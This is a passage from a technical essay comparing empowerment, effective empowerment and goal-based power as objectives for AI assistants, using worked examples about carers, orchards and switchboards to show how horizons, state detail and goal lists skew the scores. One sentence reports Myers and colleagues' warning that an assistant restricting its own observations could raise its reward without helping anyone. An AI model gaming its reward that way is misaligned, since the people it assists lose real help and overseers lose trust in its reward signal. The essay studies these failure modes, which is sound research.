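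This matters because assistants often use such substitutes. For the lander, Du and colleagues computed the variance of the final positions (their average squared distance from the mean) from ten random flights per state. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, instead count the states that the person being helped has any chance of reaching, given how that person behaves, and call this discrete choice. Two other versions take less computation: entropic choice, the entropy of the person's later state, and immediate choice, the entropy of the person's next action. Immediate choice assumes that no two actions lead to the same state.

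The example of a person on a straight street shows how far these measures can diverge. Home is position 0, and one step from there takes the person to −1 or +1. The state records only position, and the person picks every available action equally often.

| Actions | States counted | Empowerment | Entropy of position | Variance of position | Entropy of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 1 bit |
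| Left, right, stay at home | 3 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.67 | 1.58 bits |
| Left, right, eight things to do at home | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.20 | 3.32 bits |

Giving the person the option of staying at home raises their empowerment but lowers the variance by a third. Splitting that option into reading, cooking and six other pastimes leaves empowerment and the count unchanged, cuts the variance to 0.20, and more than doubles the entropy of the action. In a model that records only location, these pastimes are duplicates of one action because they all leave the person at home. An assistant that maximised the variance would count having more to do at home as a loss, while one that maximised immediate choice would value each pastime as if it were another place to go.

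Du and colleagues note that the variance assumes equal noise in every state. In their grid experiment, they tested both the variance and the count of end states, which they estimated from 1,000 sampled trajectories. When blocks enclosed the person in the centre, the assistant got the person to the goal every time with either measure, but this took 6.71 steps on average with the variance and 4.8 with the count. When the person started trapped in a corner, the assistant using the variance failed once in a hundred trials, because it sometimes blocked the goal.

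Franzmeyer and colleagues also got good results from the measure that needed the least computation. In a foraging game, a helper that maximised immediate choice did about as well as one trained on the other player's actual reward. In a test without movement, a helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers whose preferences it didn't know. The consumers failed to get what they wanted about 34 per cent of the time with a random helper and 8 per cent with one that maximised their choice, which matched the result for a helper trained on their preferences. Different actions mostly had different results in these games, so the tests don't show what happens to a person whose many actions are hard to distinguish in the model.

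Random behaviour also undercounts outcomes that require the right action at every step. In a small model from Jung and colleagues, an agent in one state can either stay there or drop into a state it can never leave. The agent's empowerment in the first state is one bit at every horizon, but the mutual information under random behaviour falls from one bit at one step to 0.2 bits at five, because only one of the 32 five-step sequences avoids the drop.

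Suppose the valley sister plants saplings that will survive their first year only if she waters them every month. She can have living trees or dead ones, so her empowerment is one bit. If she tossed a coin each month to decide whether to water them, they would survive in one year out of 4,096 on average, and the entropy of the result would be about 0.003 bits. An assistant that sampled 1,000 such years and counted the different endings would miss the living trees 78 per cent of the time. Discrete choice avoids this if the assistant has an accurate model of her behaviour. But Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper builds its model from the transitions it has observed, so an option she has never used would be missing from the count.

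### How far ahead, and in what steps

In the maze from the first empowerment experiments, the scores change with the number of steps. With one step, the score depends only on the walls next to the agent, so the map has at most five values. Salge and colleagues point out that, with one step, an agent locked in a room whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. In a three-by-three room, the scores differ at two steps, because an agent in the middle can reach 9 squares and an agent in the field can reach 13.

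With more steps, the map begins to show how central each square is. With a hundred steps, the agent can reach any square from any other, so every square in the ten-by-ten maze scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. An assistant looking that far ahead would have no reason to prefer one square over another.

A long horizon can hide differences between people's lives. Suppose a man expects to care for his mother for five years and can't move in that time. With a one-year horizon, he can end up in only one town. With a ten-year horizon, he can end up in any town that a man who was free to move all along can, so their scores for location are equal. The measure depends only on the final state, so the five years when he couldn't move don't affect his score.

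A score computed over a short horizon leaves out effects that take longer to appear. Suppose fruit trees die after three years of neglect and new ones take ten years to bear, and the state records only whether a piece of land bears fruit. The valley sister has a mature orchard and her neighbour has a bare field. At a horizon of one year, the orchard adds nothing to her score, because the trees will bear whether she tends them or not. At five years, it adds one bit to her score, and the neighbour has none. At fifteen years, they have one bit each, because the neighbour can plant trees that will bear within that time.

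Trust behaves similarly. Missing one visit to a friend makes no difference by the following week, so with a one-week horizon, the ability to keep up the friendship adds nothing to the score. Destruction is usually faster. If the action set includes felling the trees, the valley sister gets her full bit at any horizon, because she could cut them down this afternoon. An insult can end a friendship just as quickly.

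More detail in the state can partly make up for a short horizon. If the state records the height of young trees, the neighbour gains a bit within the first year by being able to plant some. Recording how far trust has grown would help in the same way, provided a single visit changes it measurably.

The length of each step also affects the score. If an agent chooses between two actions at each step, its score over a year can be at most one bit with yearly steps, 12 bits with monthly steps, and 365 bits with daily steps. To look further ahead without multiplying the number of sequences, Jung and colleagues held each action constant for several ticks of the simulation in some of their tasks. This can't raise a score, because the remaining sequences are a subset of the original ones. It can lower the score of anyone whose options depend on mixing actions. For example, a woman who could work in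 the city all week and spend every weekend in the valley has to choose one or the other if each action lasts a year.

Jung and colleagues chose the horizon, the length of the steps and the amount of noise by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that produced the behaviour they wanted. This worked well for tasks such as balancing a pole, where everybody agrees on what counts as success. But people disagree about how somebody should live, so a designer who adjusted the horizon until the scores looked right would be relying on a prior view of which lives deserve high scores.

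Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their helper with horizons of one, three and twelve steps. In one scenario, the agent it was helping could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper did this only when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choices. In another scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. With a short horizon and a lot of weight on later steps, the helper blocked the entrance to the passage, because positions inside it offered the other agent few choices.

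A longer horizon solved both problems for Franzmeyer and colleagues' helper, but this doesn't hold for every method. They also ran Du and colleagues' assistant at every horizon from one to twelve steps. It opened the door only at horizons of two to five and left the passage clear only at one and two, so only a horizon of two worked in both scenarios. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that this assistant's measure mixed the helper's own options with those of the agent it was helping. Yang and colleagues used a horizon of three steps in all their experiments, which covers much of a five-by-five grid but would cover very little of something that develops over a long time, such as a friendship.

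### Three ways to model a commitment

A designer could describe the commitment of the man who looks after his mother as an action he has but doesn't take, an action he no longer has, or a pattern in his behaviour.

If the model keeps the action of leaving, his empowerment doesn't change when he decides to stay, because empowerment doesn't depend on how he actually behaves. He scores the same as a man in the same position who hasn't decided. On this description, the complaint that empowerment penalises devotion is mistaken. But empowerment also gives abandoning his mother the same weight as any other option.

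If the model removes the action, his score falls, as it did in the village example when the state recorded only towns. Removing it is right if he can't leave, perhaps because he can't afford a replacement carer. It is much harder to defend if he could leave but never would, and the designer removed the action for that reason, as happened with the valley sister's list of life decisions. The model then treats his unwillingness to leave as an inability to leave.

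Removing an action from one party can increase what another can do. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a robot's promise not to take an action deletes that action, and different histories of promises count as different states. The model also assumes that people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. A robot that commits to obeying a spoken command therefore gives people a reason to use the command, and can increase their power. A son's promise to be home by six could do the same for his mother, while lowering his own score somewhat. But Heitzig and Potham hold people's expectations of one another fixed, so their model wouldn't account for a new promise between two people unless the designer changed those expectations.

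If the model describes the commitment as a pattern of behaviour, empowerment stays the same but effective empowerment falls. The reason is the middle part of the ceiling formula, I(A; S′) ≤ H(A). Suppose a woman chooses each evening between going home and going somewhere else, and goes home with probability 0.99. The entropy of her choice is:

H(A) = −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Her effective empowerment for the evening can't exceed 0.08 bits, while somebody who is equally likely to do either can score up to one bit. Over a week of independent evenings, the limits are 0.57 bits and 7 bits. Adding detail to the state, such as every conversation she has at home, doesn't raise her limit, because H(A) depends only on her actions. The same limit is the basis for assistants that complete predictable text on the assumption that the writer loses little influence.

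A finer list of actions can raise her score. Suppose "going home" covers eight ways of spending the evening that she chooses equally often, and the state records which one she chose. The entropy of her action is then 0.08 + 0.99 × 3, or 3.05 bits. If each choice reliably has its own result, her effective empowerment is also 3.05 bits, which is higher than the undecided person's if that person does only one thing in each place. Her earlier score was low because the model had only one action for all her evenings at home. But if somebody does the same thing at home every night, and intends to, no accurate list of actions would raise the limit on their score.

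Myers and colleagues prove their guarantee about rewards by assuming that a person will come to behave in ways that cover all the states evenly and that, given unlimited time, the person can reach any state. The woman who nearly always goes home doesn't meet the first assumption in a model that records where she spends her evenings, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her there.

Goal-based power has a related difficulty with habits. Heitzig and Potham model a person as sometimes following a default behaviour and otherwise pursuing a goal. Suppose the woman goes home out of habit on 99 evenings in 100, even when her goal is to be elsewhere. She then achieves the goal of being at home with probability 1 and the goal of being elsewhere with probability 0.01. At ζ = 2 her power is about 0.0001 bits, compared with one bit without the habit. Such a low score is reasonable if the habit is a compulsion,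 but not if she goes home because she prefers to. Heitzig and Potham's equations allow the default behaviour to depend on the goal, so a designer can avoid the problem by switching the habit off whenever she wants something else.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a more general point about purposeful behaviour using directed information, a version of mutual information for people who adjust their actions as they go. If a person pursuing a given goal always responds to the same circumstances with the same action, their actions generate no further directed information once an observer knows the goal. The person can therefore score zero even when they fully achieve the goal.

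The result changes if the observer doesn't know the goal. The person's actions then vary with the goal, and the directed information they generate equals what the observer could learn about the goal by watching. With N equally likely goals, the observer can learn at most log₂ N bits, and less if several goals lead to the same behaviour. For example, if a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, the observer can learn at most one bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 one-step situations in which people pursued one of five equally likely goals. On average, the people generated 0.50 bits out of a possible 0.59, so pursuing goals doesn't by itself lead to a low score.

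The score falls as the observer gets better at predicting the goal. If a stranger thinks the woman is equally likely to want any of eight things this evening, and she would act differently for each, her score can be as high as three bits. For her sister, who is 99 per cent sure that she will go home, the limit is 0.08 bits if going home and going elsewhere are the only two behaviours considered. An assistant that has worked with the woman for years can also predict her well. As its predictions improve, her effective empowerment goes down, even though she can still do everything she could do before.

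## What very detailed and learned representations do to the score

If a life scores low because the model leaves out what matters in it, adding detail to the outcomes can raise the score. It can't lower anybody's score, so the man who cares for his mother and the sister who keeps the orchard would lose nothing. But a detailed enough state gives the same score to everyone with the same available actions, and long before that point it includes many differences that people can control but don't care about.

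### When the state records every action

Salge and colleagues describe an agent that senses its position and every action it has taken. Any two different action sequences then lead to different states, even if both end on the same square, because the records differ. The score is therefore the logarithm of the number of action sequences, wherever the agent starts. In the ten-by-ten maze, with five actions and five steps, every square would score 11.61 bits. When the agent sensed only its position, the scores differed from square to square, and those differences made the calculation useful.

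The three-by-three room shows how the differences disappear. Suppose a person makes two moves, starting either in the middle or in a corner.

| What the state records | From the middle | From a corner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 9 states, 3.17 bits | 6 states, 2.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Position and the latest move | 21 states, 4.39 bits | 13 states, 3.70 bits | 0.69 bits |
| Position and both moves | 25 states, 4.64 bits | 25 states, 4.64 bits | none |

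Recording only the latest move slightly widens the gap. Recording both moves closes it, because walking into the wall twice counts as a different outcome from standing still twice.

Noise makes no difference to this result. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it also equals the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains once the later state is known:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

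A state that contains the actions leaves no uncertainty about them, so the last term is zero. Empowerment then equals the maximum of H(A), n log₂ k bits, regardless of how the world responds. A dead light switch provides one bit because the state records whether it was flipped, and a prisoner scores as much as a free person with the same list of movements.

Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". A being that knows everything and can do anything sees no structure in the world, and has to act through somebody with limited knowledge and power, as the gods did through the fighters at Troy. The problem can arise whenever an agent can distinguish far more states than it has action sequences, or the reverse. The maze with a hundred-step horizon is an example of the reverse, because the agent has so many action sequences that it can reach every square from anywhere. Salge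 and colleagues conclude that the scores are meaningful only if the agent's sensing and acting are both limited, and they leave open what those limits should be.

With a full record, the carer would therefore no longer score low, but he would score the same as a man in a cell. If the model gave the two men different action sets, their scores would differ only because one set contained more actions. Instead of deciding which outcomes count, the designer would have to decide how finely to divide the actions, and that choice would determine which man scored higher.

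Effective empowerment goes wrong in a different way when there is a full record of the person's actions. It uses their actual behaviour, so it then equals H(A), the unpredictability of what the person does, regardless of what those actions bring about. This case is realistic because a chat log or a document keeps nearly everything that a person types into it.

### Switches that control nothing

A model can go wrong even when it is far less detailed than a full record. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a robot that chooses between seven useless switches and open routes to four goals. The switches score 9 bits, while the routes score 3.70 bits.

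The person starts in a hub connected to four rooms, each a possible goal. They can try to enter one of the rooms, flip one of seven switches, or wait, which makes twelve actions. The robot can't see the goal, and it decides which actions work. If it enables the switches, it blocks the rooms, and trying to enter one has the same result as waiting. Each step then has eight distinguishable results, so three steps have 8³ = 512 possible sequences. If it opens the rooms, it freezes the switches. A person who enters a room stays there, so only the room and the time of entry can vary. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 sequences of states, plus one in which the person never leaves the hub.

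With N goals, m switches and T steps, the two scores are:

switches: T log₂(m + 1)

open rooms: log₂(NT + 1)

Each extra step multiplies the number of switch sequences by eight but adds only four to the number of room sequences. At 30 steps, the switch score is 90 bits and the room score is 6.92 bits. Adding switches raises only the switch score, so with 100 switches it is 19.97 bits at three steps, while the room score stays at 3.70. The gap grows without limit as steps or switches are added. The switch score is higher at every horizon if there are more switches than goals, and fewer switches are needed at longer horizons. Even a single switch scores higher than the four rooms from five steps onwards. At five steps, it allows 32 sequences and the rooms allow 21.

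Part of the gap comes from counting whole sequences of states, which is a very detailed representation. If only the final state counts, seven switches score at most 7 bits, however long the horizon. But each switch added to the board can still raise the score by up to 1 bit if the horizon is long enough, while the score for the open rooms stays the same.

The same arithmetic applies to the man in the village. In the model with ten towns and eight ties, he could reach 256 states by staying and 20 by taking the job. Suppose the state also records light switches, and the flat that comes with the job has four more of them than his cottage. The extra switches multiply the number of states he can reach by taking the job by 16, which puts the job ahead by about a third of a bit. Including everything in the state does count his friendships, but in this model each one he can keep or lose is worth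 one bit, the same as a lamp he can leave on or off.

Researchers who work with large simulated worlds choose for themselves which variables the score covers. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to seek states from which they can carry out many distinguishable skills, which gives a lower bound on the agent's own empowerment. It warns that without a choice of variables, an agent could score highly by "perturbing controllable but meaningless variables". In Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies, the agent observes 1,345 numbers, but the score covers only its inventory. The researchers left out health, hunger and thirst because including them would reward skills such as lowering one's own health. In a task with three cubes, the score covers only the cubes' nine coordinates. The agent can still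 use everything it observes to decide what to do.

The Crafter agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear. A house isn't part of the inventory, so it presumably raised the score by keeping the agent alive to gather and make more things. A designer doesn't have to list everything useful, because unlisted things like houses can still raise the score, though only through their effects on what is listed.

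### How often empowerment and goals agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a quantity they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal G and the sequence of states that follows:

I(G; S₁, …, S_T) = H(G) − H(G | S₁, …, S_T)

This measures how much an observer who knew only the list of possible goals could learn about the person's goal by watching. With four equally likely goals, it can't exceed 2 bits. The open rooms reach that maximum because the person walks into whichever room they want. The switchboard gives zero because a person who keeps trying to enter a blocked room produces the same states whichever room they want. The person might use the switches to signal their goal instead, but that could reveal at most 2 bits, so at least 7 of the switchboard's 9 bits carry no information about the goal.

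Goal revelation doesn't measure success either. Suppose a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one they want nine times in ten and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each choice delivers the other goal, an observer can infer what the person wanted just as well, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that high goal-based power guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation, and that goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

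The switchboard was built to make a point, so they also tested how often the measures disagree in random environments. They simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each, giving 50,000 one-step situations. In each state, the person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of the environments.

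The agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests. Picking one of the 50 states at random would give a match only 2 per cent of the time. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75, so they put two randomly chosen states in the same order about 88 per cent of the time. In these environments, an assistant that chose the state with the most empowerment would usually have chosen one with high goal revelation too.

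But the set-up favours agreement, as they point out. All five outcomes are possible goals, so these environments contain nothing like a switch that the person can control but has no use for. Adding such outcomes can reduce the agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the environments grew, from a rank correlation of 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A detailed model of somebody's life has far more than eight outcomes, and most of them are nobody's goal, so the simulation gives little reason to think that including everything in the model would work.

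### Features learned from behaviour

In the models so far, people defined the states by hand. In the method of Myers and colleagues, neural networks learn to turn the raw state, such as a grid or an image, into features, which are lists of numbers that later calculations use in place of the state.

The method stores what happens while the person and the assistant act together. It then draws examples from the store, each with a state, the action each party took there, and the state a random number of steps later. One network turns the starting state and both actions into a list of numbers. A second does the same with only the starting state and the assistant's action. A third turns the later state into a list of the same length.

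The networks learn by matching. The method multiplies the list for a start by the list for a later state, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It adjusts the networks until this total is higher for the later state that really followed than for later states that belong to other examples in the same batch. If the training works, the totals approximate two logarithms, give or take a constant:

with the person's action: log [P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state)]

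without it: log [P(later state | state, assistant's action) / P(later state)]

Subtracting the second from the first measures how much the person's action changed the chances of what followed. The average of this difference is the effective empowerment at that state. The assistant receives the difference as a reward and learns to act so that future rewards are high. The method then collects new behaviour with the improved assistant and repeats the process.

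Suppose a woman visits her neighbour on half of her free afternoons. The two are on good terms a month later with probability 0.9 if she visits and 0.5 if she doesn't, so the overall probability is 0.7. A visit followed by good terms therefore gives the assistant a score of log₂(0.9/0.7), or 0.36 bits. If she visits on 99 afternoons in 100, the overall probability is 0.896, and the same visit and result give it 0.006 bits.

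The raw data, the matching task and the other examples in the batch, rather than a designer, determine which differences the features keep. The features can't keep a difference that is missing from the raw data. Training encourages them to keep a difference only if it helps with the matching, which requires that different starts or actions tend to lead to different sides of it. If the other examples in the batch come from very different situations, crude features are enough to find the right match.

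*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies a similar matching method to transcripts of AI agents at work. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into numbers, a small trainable network adjusts them, and the wrong answers it learns to reject come from other transcripts. In a small grid world, the estimates closely follow a direct calculation of empowerment. With transcripts from many households, though, names and places alone would probably be enough to tell one transcript from another, so the training would do little to make the features capture a slight cooling between two friends.

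*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) works out which differences between states an agent's features preserve under ideal conditions, where the agent maximises its own empowerment and the features keep only what the calculation needs. Features of a starting state leave out anything that doesn't affect what the agent can do next, so two spots in a maze that differ only in wall colour get the same features. Features of a later state leave out anything that gives no information about how the agent behaved. If chance decides whether a door is locked or open, the two possibilities get the same features as later states but different features as starting states, because the agent can do more when the door is open.

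The second rule can leave out differences that matter to people. Suppose a man writes to his estranged sister, and she answers half the time, whatever he writes. The rule would give her answer and her silence the same features because neither reveals anything about his letter, even though the difference may matter more to him than anything else that happens that year.

Merging outcomes in this way doesn't change the score, because it removes only differences that carry no information about the person's actions. Ideal features therefore give the same score as the raw data. They drop the colour of the walls but keep every switch on the switchboard, because the person can control the switches. Learning the features spares a designer the work of listing variables, but it doesn't separate what people care about from what they can merely change. Ji and colleagues also used learned features and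 still had to choose the variables by hand.

The features that Myers and colleagues learn may fall short of this ideal. They are a kind of successor representation, which predicts the states that follow under a particular way of behaving. Bastankhah and colleagues point out that such features depend on the behaviour that produced the data. Here the data come from a person who has no reason to try every option, so they may contain nothing about some of them.

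In 2024, Myers and colleagues tested the method in the grid of heavy blocks that Du and colleagues had used for their earlier assistant. With two blocks, the new assistant learned more slowly but ended up about as good as the earlier one. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new assistant did much better, and the earlier one did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

In Overcooked, the assistants worked with a simulated cook trained to imitate recorded play. The learned-features assistant scored highest in all three kitchens, including the cramped one. In one of the other two, it scored 72, against 60 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 59 for a random one. In the other, which was ring-shaped, it scored 8.4, against 6.0 for each of the others. In one episode there, it waited for the cook to put an onion into an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another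 pot was nearly full. This gave the cook's choice more effect on what happened next.

No real people took part in these experiments. The method also assumes that the person and the assistant share one state, and Myers and colleagues warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might raise its reward without helping anyone. Later researchers, including Ji and colleagues, have used related methods to build more capable game-playing agents. Later work has also applied the objective to text.

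### Assistants that write what is predictable

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, the state is the text of a program. The assistant suggests text, the programmer accepts or rejects it and adds more, and this repeats until the program is finished.

The training uses existing programs and needs no ratings from people. It cuts a program at a random point and gives a language model the text before the cut. The model then estimates how probable the real continuation is, one token (a short piece of text) at a time. The method keeps the longest continuation that satisfies:

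−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

The designer sets the threshold η (eta). At η = 0.32, the continuation as a whole must have a probability above 80 per cent. The assistant learns to write exactly that continuation and then stop. The bound that predictability places on effective empowerment justifies this.

In this setting, the bound is exact as long as nobody deletes anything. The program then records every token the programmer adds, so effective empowerment equals the unpredictability of what the programmer types. A variable's name may be as hard to predict as the choice of an algorithm, and it would then count just as much, although it doesn't affect what the program does.

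In the first experiments, Gemma 3 played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With Llama 3.1 8B as the empowerment assistant, 17.6 per cent of the programs passed every test. The best alternative, the same model trained to write the next 20 tokens, reached 7.0 per cent. When a larger Llama model played the programmer, the empowerment assistant reached 28.2 per cent and the best alternative, the untrained assistant, reached 17.0 per cent. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant and the larger Llama as the programmer, the figures were 21.8 and 19.8 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Each assistant had also been trained on programs written by the same model it later helped.

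The researchers then ran a study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was the untrained model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
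| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Seventeen of the 18 participants also said that they had to delete the empowerment assistant's work less often. They rated its suggestions as more relevant 61 per cent of the time, but this could easily be chance with so few people.

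People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less and stopped sooner, but it's less clear that they liked it for leaving the important decisions to them. They rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant, and these figures imply that they accepted about 17 from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the other. The study had no equally quiet assistant that chose its stopping points in some other way. The threshold was also much looser than in the simulations, because participants in a pilot had preferred η = 4. At that setting, the whole continuation needs a probability of just over 6 per cent, so ten tokens with a probability of 76 per cent each would qualify. All the problems were programming exercises, and the researchers leave more general coding for later work.

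Nobody has reported testing this method on the things people do for each other, so we can only infer its effect there. Suppose a woman messages her father every evening to ask whether he has taken his tablets and to wish him good night. A language model that had read a year of these messages might give tonight's a probability of 0.9. That comes to 0.15 bits, well under the stricter threshold, so the assistant would write the whole message for her. The method would treat her routine act of care as boilerplate, a low-value choice that she could hand over with almost no loss.

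As with the woman who nearly always goes home, a richer model wouldn't correct this. Recording her father's relief or his trust in her afterwards would have no effect, and recording more of what came before would on average make her easier to predict.

A line of code does the same thing whoever types it, but her father may care whether his daughter wrote to him herself. A defender of the method could reply that she can reject the assistant's suggestions, and that she might be glad to have someone else reorder his prescriptions. That reply works for the coding assistant, but *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* also discusses future assistants that would automatically take actions a person would predictably take, and the message to her father would be among the first they took over.

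## Counting attainable goals instead of states

Goal-based power, log₂ Σ P(g)^ζ, depends on a person's chance P(g) of attaining each goal g on a list, so it can avoid counting differences that people can control but don't care about. A board of switches adds nothing to the score if no goal on the list involves switches.

Dividing states more finely doesn't change a score that counts attainable goals, as long as the goal list and the model of the person's behaviour stay the same. A person attains a goal by reaching any of the states in it, so splitting those states doesn't change the probability of attaining it. In the village example, dividing ten towns into 10,000 settlements added ten bits to the empowerment of the man who takes the job, but it adds nothing to his goal-based power if his list has one goal per town.

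### From the axioms to the formula

Heitzig and Potham derived the formula in 2026 from axioms, which are conditions that they think any such score should meet. Four of them matter most here:

- All goals count alike. The score depends on the probabilities, not on which goal has which probability.
- Unreachable goals add nothing. A list can include flying unaided without changing anybody's score.
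- Reliability raises the score. If a person's chances of attaining two goals change from 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.7, the score goes up.
- Independent situations add up. Suppose a person's work and home life don't affect each other, and each goal on the list pairs one goal from work with one from home. The score for the whole is then the sum of the scores for the parts.

Two further axioms are that raising any probability raises the score, and that a goal the person is equally likely to attain in two situations does not affect which situation ranks higher. Given these axioms and the equal treatment of goals, a 1959 theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu shows that the score must be an increasing function F of a sum, to which each goal contributes an amount f(P) that depends only on its own probability P.

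The other axioms determine f and F. Unreachable goals add nothing, so f(0) = 0. The preference for reliability makes f curve upwards, so raising a probability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds more than raising it from 0.1 to 0.2. Heitzig and Potham also require that multiplying every probability by the same factor, as an equal delay to every goal would do, never changes which situation ranks higher. Only a power of P meets all these conditions, so f(P) = P^ζ up to a constant factor, with ζ > 1.

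For independent situations, the probability of attaining both goals in a pair is the product of their probabilities. The total over all pairs is then the product of the two separate totals:

Σ Σ (P(g) P(h))^ζ = Σ P(g)^ζ × Σ P(h)^ζ

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and base 2 gives the answer in bits.

The axioms allow any exponent ζ above one. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 by comparing full control with none. If the goals are k separate outcomes and the person can bring about any of them with certainty, the score is log₂ k. If each outcome has probability 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. They think the second score should be as far below zero as the first is above it, which requires ζ = 2.

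Treating all goals alike makes sense for an assistant that has no beliefs about what people want. But whoever writes the list of goals decides what counts as one goal.

### Splitting a goal

Suppose a woman can attain any of four goals with certainty: a home in the valley, a close friend, a place in the choir and paid work. Her score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The designer then replaces "paid work" with five goals, one for each local employer who would hire her. She now has eight attainable goals and scores 3 bits, although she can't do anything new. Splitting each of the original four goals into five attainable versions would have raised her score by 2.32 bits, from 2 bits to 4.32.

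The example of the man who can stay in his village or take the job shows how much this matters for comparing lives. As before, if he stays, he lives in one town and can keep up any of eight ties. If he takes the job, he can live in any of ten towns but has time for only one particular tie. The goals describe his situation at the end of the year, with no discount for delay.

| What the goal list contains | If he stays as a carer | If he takes the job |
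|---|---|---|
| Living in each town, and keeping up each tie | 9 attainable goals, 3.17 bits | 11 attainable goals, 3.46 bits |
| Every combination of a town and a set of ties | 256 attainable goals, 8 bits | 20 attainable goals, 4.32 bits |
| Living in each settlement, and keeping up each tie | 9 attainable goals, 3.17 bits | 10,001 attainable goals, 13.29 bits |

The first two lists use the same towns and ties but rank the two lives in opposite orders. They differ only in whether "live in this town and keep these five friends" counts as one goal or six.

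The requirements on the list do little to settle this. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham required the list to be wide enough that whatever happens fulfils at least one goal. A two-entry list, "all eight ties intact" and "at least one tie lapsed", meets that requirement and gives staying one bit and the job none. Another two-entry list, "living in the capital" and "living elsewhere", gives the job one bit and staying none. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the score because some goals come in many more variations than others or are much broader.

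If a designer avoids the choice by listing every possible set of outcomes as a goal, almost everyone gets nearly the same score. With ten possible outcomes, a person who can reach only one can attain 512 of the sets and scores 9 bits, while a person who can reach all ten can attain 1,023 and scores just under 10 bits.

Some goals also concern a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that these fit the same framework if each state records the history that led to it. In their version, a goal counts from the moment its attainment is guaranteed. The goal of entering the room therefore counts from the moment of entry, but the goal of never entering it counts only from the end of the period. As a result, any discount for delay reduces the value of keeping something much more than the value of getting something. At a discount factor of 0.99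 per step, which Heitzig and Potham used in their 2025 experiment, a goal attained at the first step contributes 0.98 to the total when ζ is 2, while keeping a promise for a hundred steps contributes 0.13. A goal list could likewise include growing old in the house where one was born and still give it very little weight.

### When somebody else decides the details

Describing outcomes in more detail can lower a goal-based power score if chance or another person decides the details, but it can never lower an empowerment score.

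Suppose the designer replaces the woman's goal of having a close friend with four versions, according to whether the friend marries and whether she stays in the valley. The friend decides both, and the model gives each version probability ¼, whichever one the woman aims for. At ζ = 2, the four versions together contribute 4 × (¼)² = ¼, while the undivided goal contributed 1. The woman's score falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3.25, or 1.70 bits. If she could choose the version herself, the four would contribute 4, and her score would rise to 2.81 bits.

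Her empowerment would not have changed, because her friend's decisions carry no information about her own actions. Goal-based power falls because its exponent penalises uncertainty. Splitting a certain goal into m equally likely versions that the person can't influence multiplies its contribution by m^(1−ζ). With four versions and ζ = 2, the contribution returns to its original value only if the woman can get whichever version she wants half the time. She would need considerable influence over whether her friend marries or moves away, which is an odd requirement for a measure of how well placed she is.

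Splitting goals this way lowers the score most for people whose goals involve others. In the first row of the table, suppose the designer splits each tie in two according to something the friend decides with even odds. The score for staying falls from 3.17 bits to 2.32, while the score for the job falls only from 3.46 to 3.39. If all four of the woman's goals depended on other people the way her friendship does, she would score zero, the same as someone with only one possible outcome. With sixteen versions of each goal, she would score −2 bits.

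It's reasonable to prefer a lift that goes to the right floor every time, but the formula applies the same exponent to a friend who makes up her own mind. A smaller exponent reduces the effect, so at ζ = 1.1 the four versions of the friendship together contribute 0.87. Setting ζ to exactly 1 removes the effect, but it also removes the preference for reliability that the axioms require.

A defender of the measure could correctly reply that the woman has no power over whether her friend marries, but she can still have a close friend, and the new list no longer includes that goal. The designer could keep the original goal alongside its four versions, which would bring her score to 2.09 bits. Adding a goal never lowers the score, but replacing one can. The 2026 axioms allow overlapping goals, although Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that a natural choice might be a list in which every outcome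 belongs to exactly one goal, which would rule out overlap. Overlapping goals also count the same achievement at several levels of detail, so the designer has to decide how many levels each part of life should have.

### Making every state a goal

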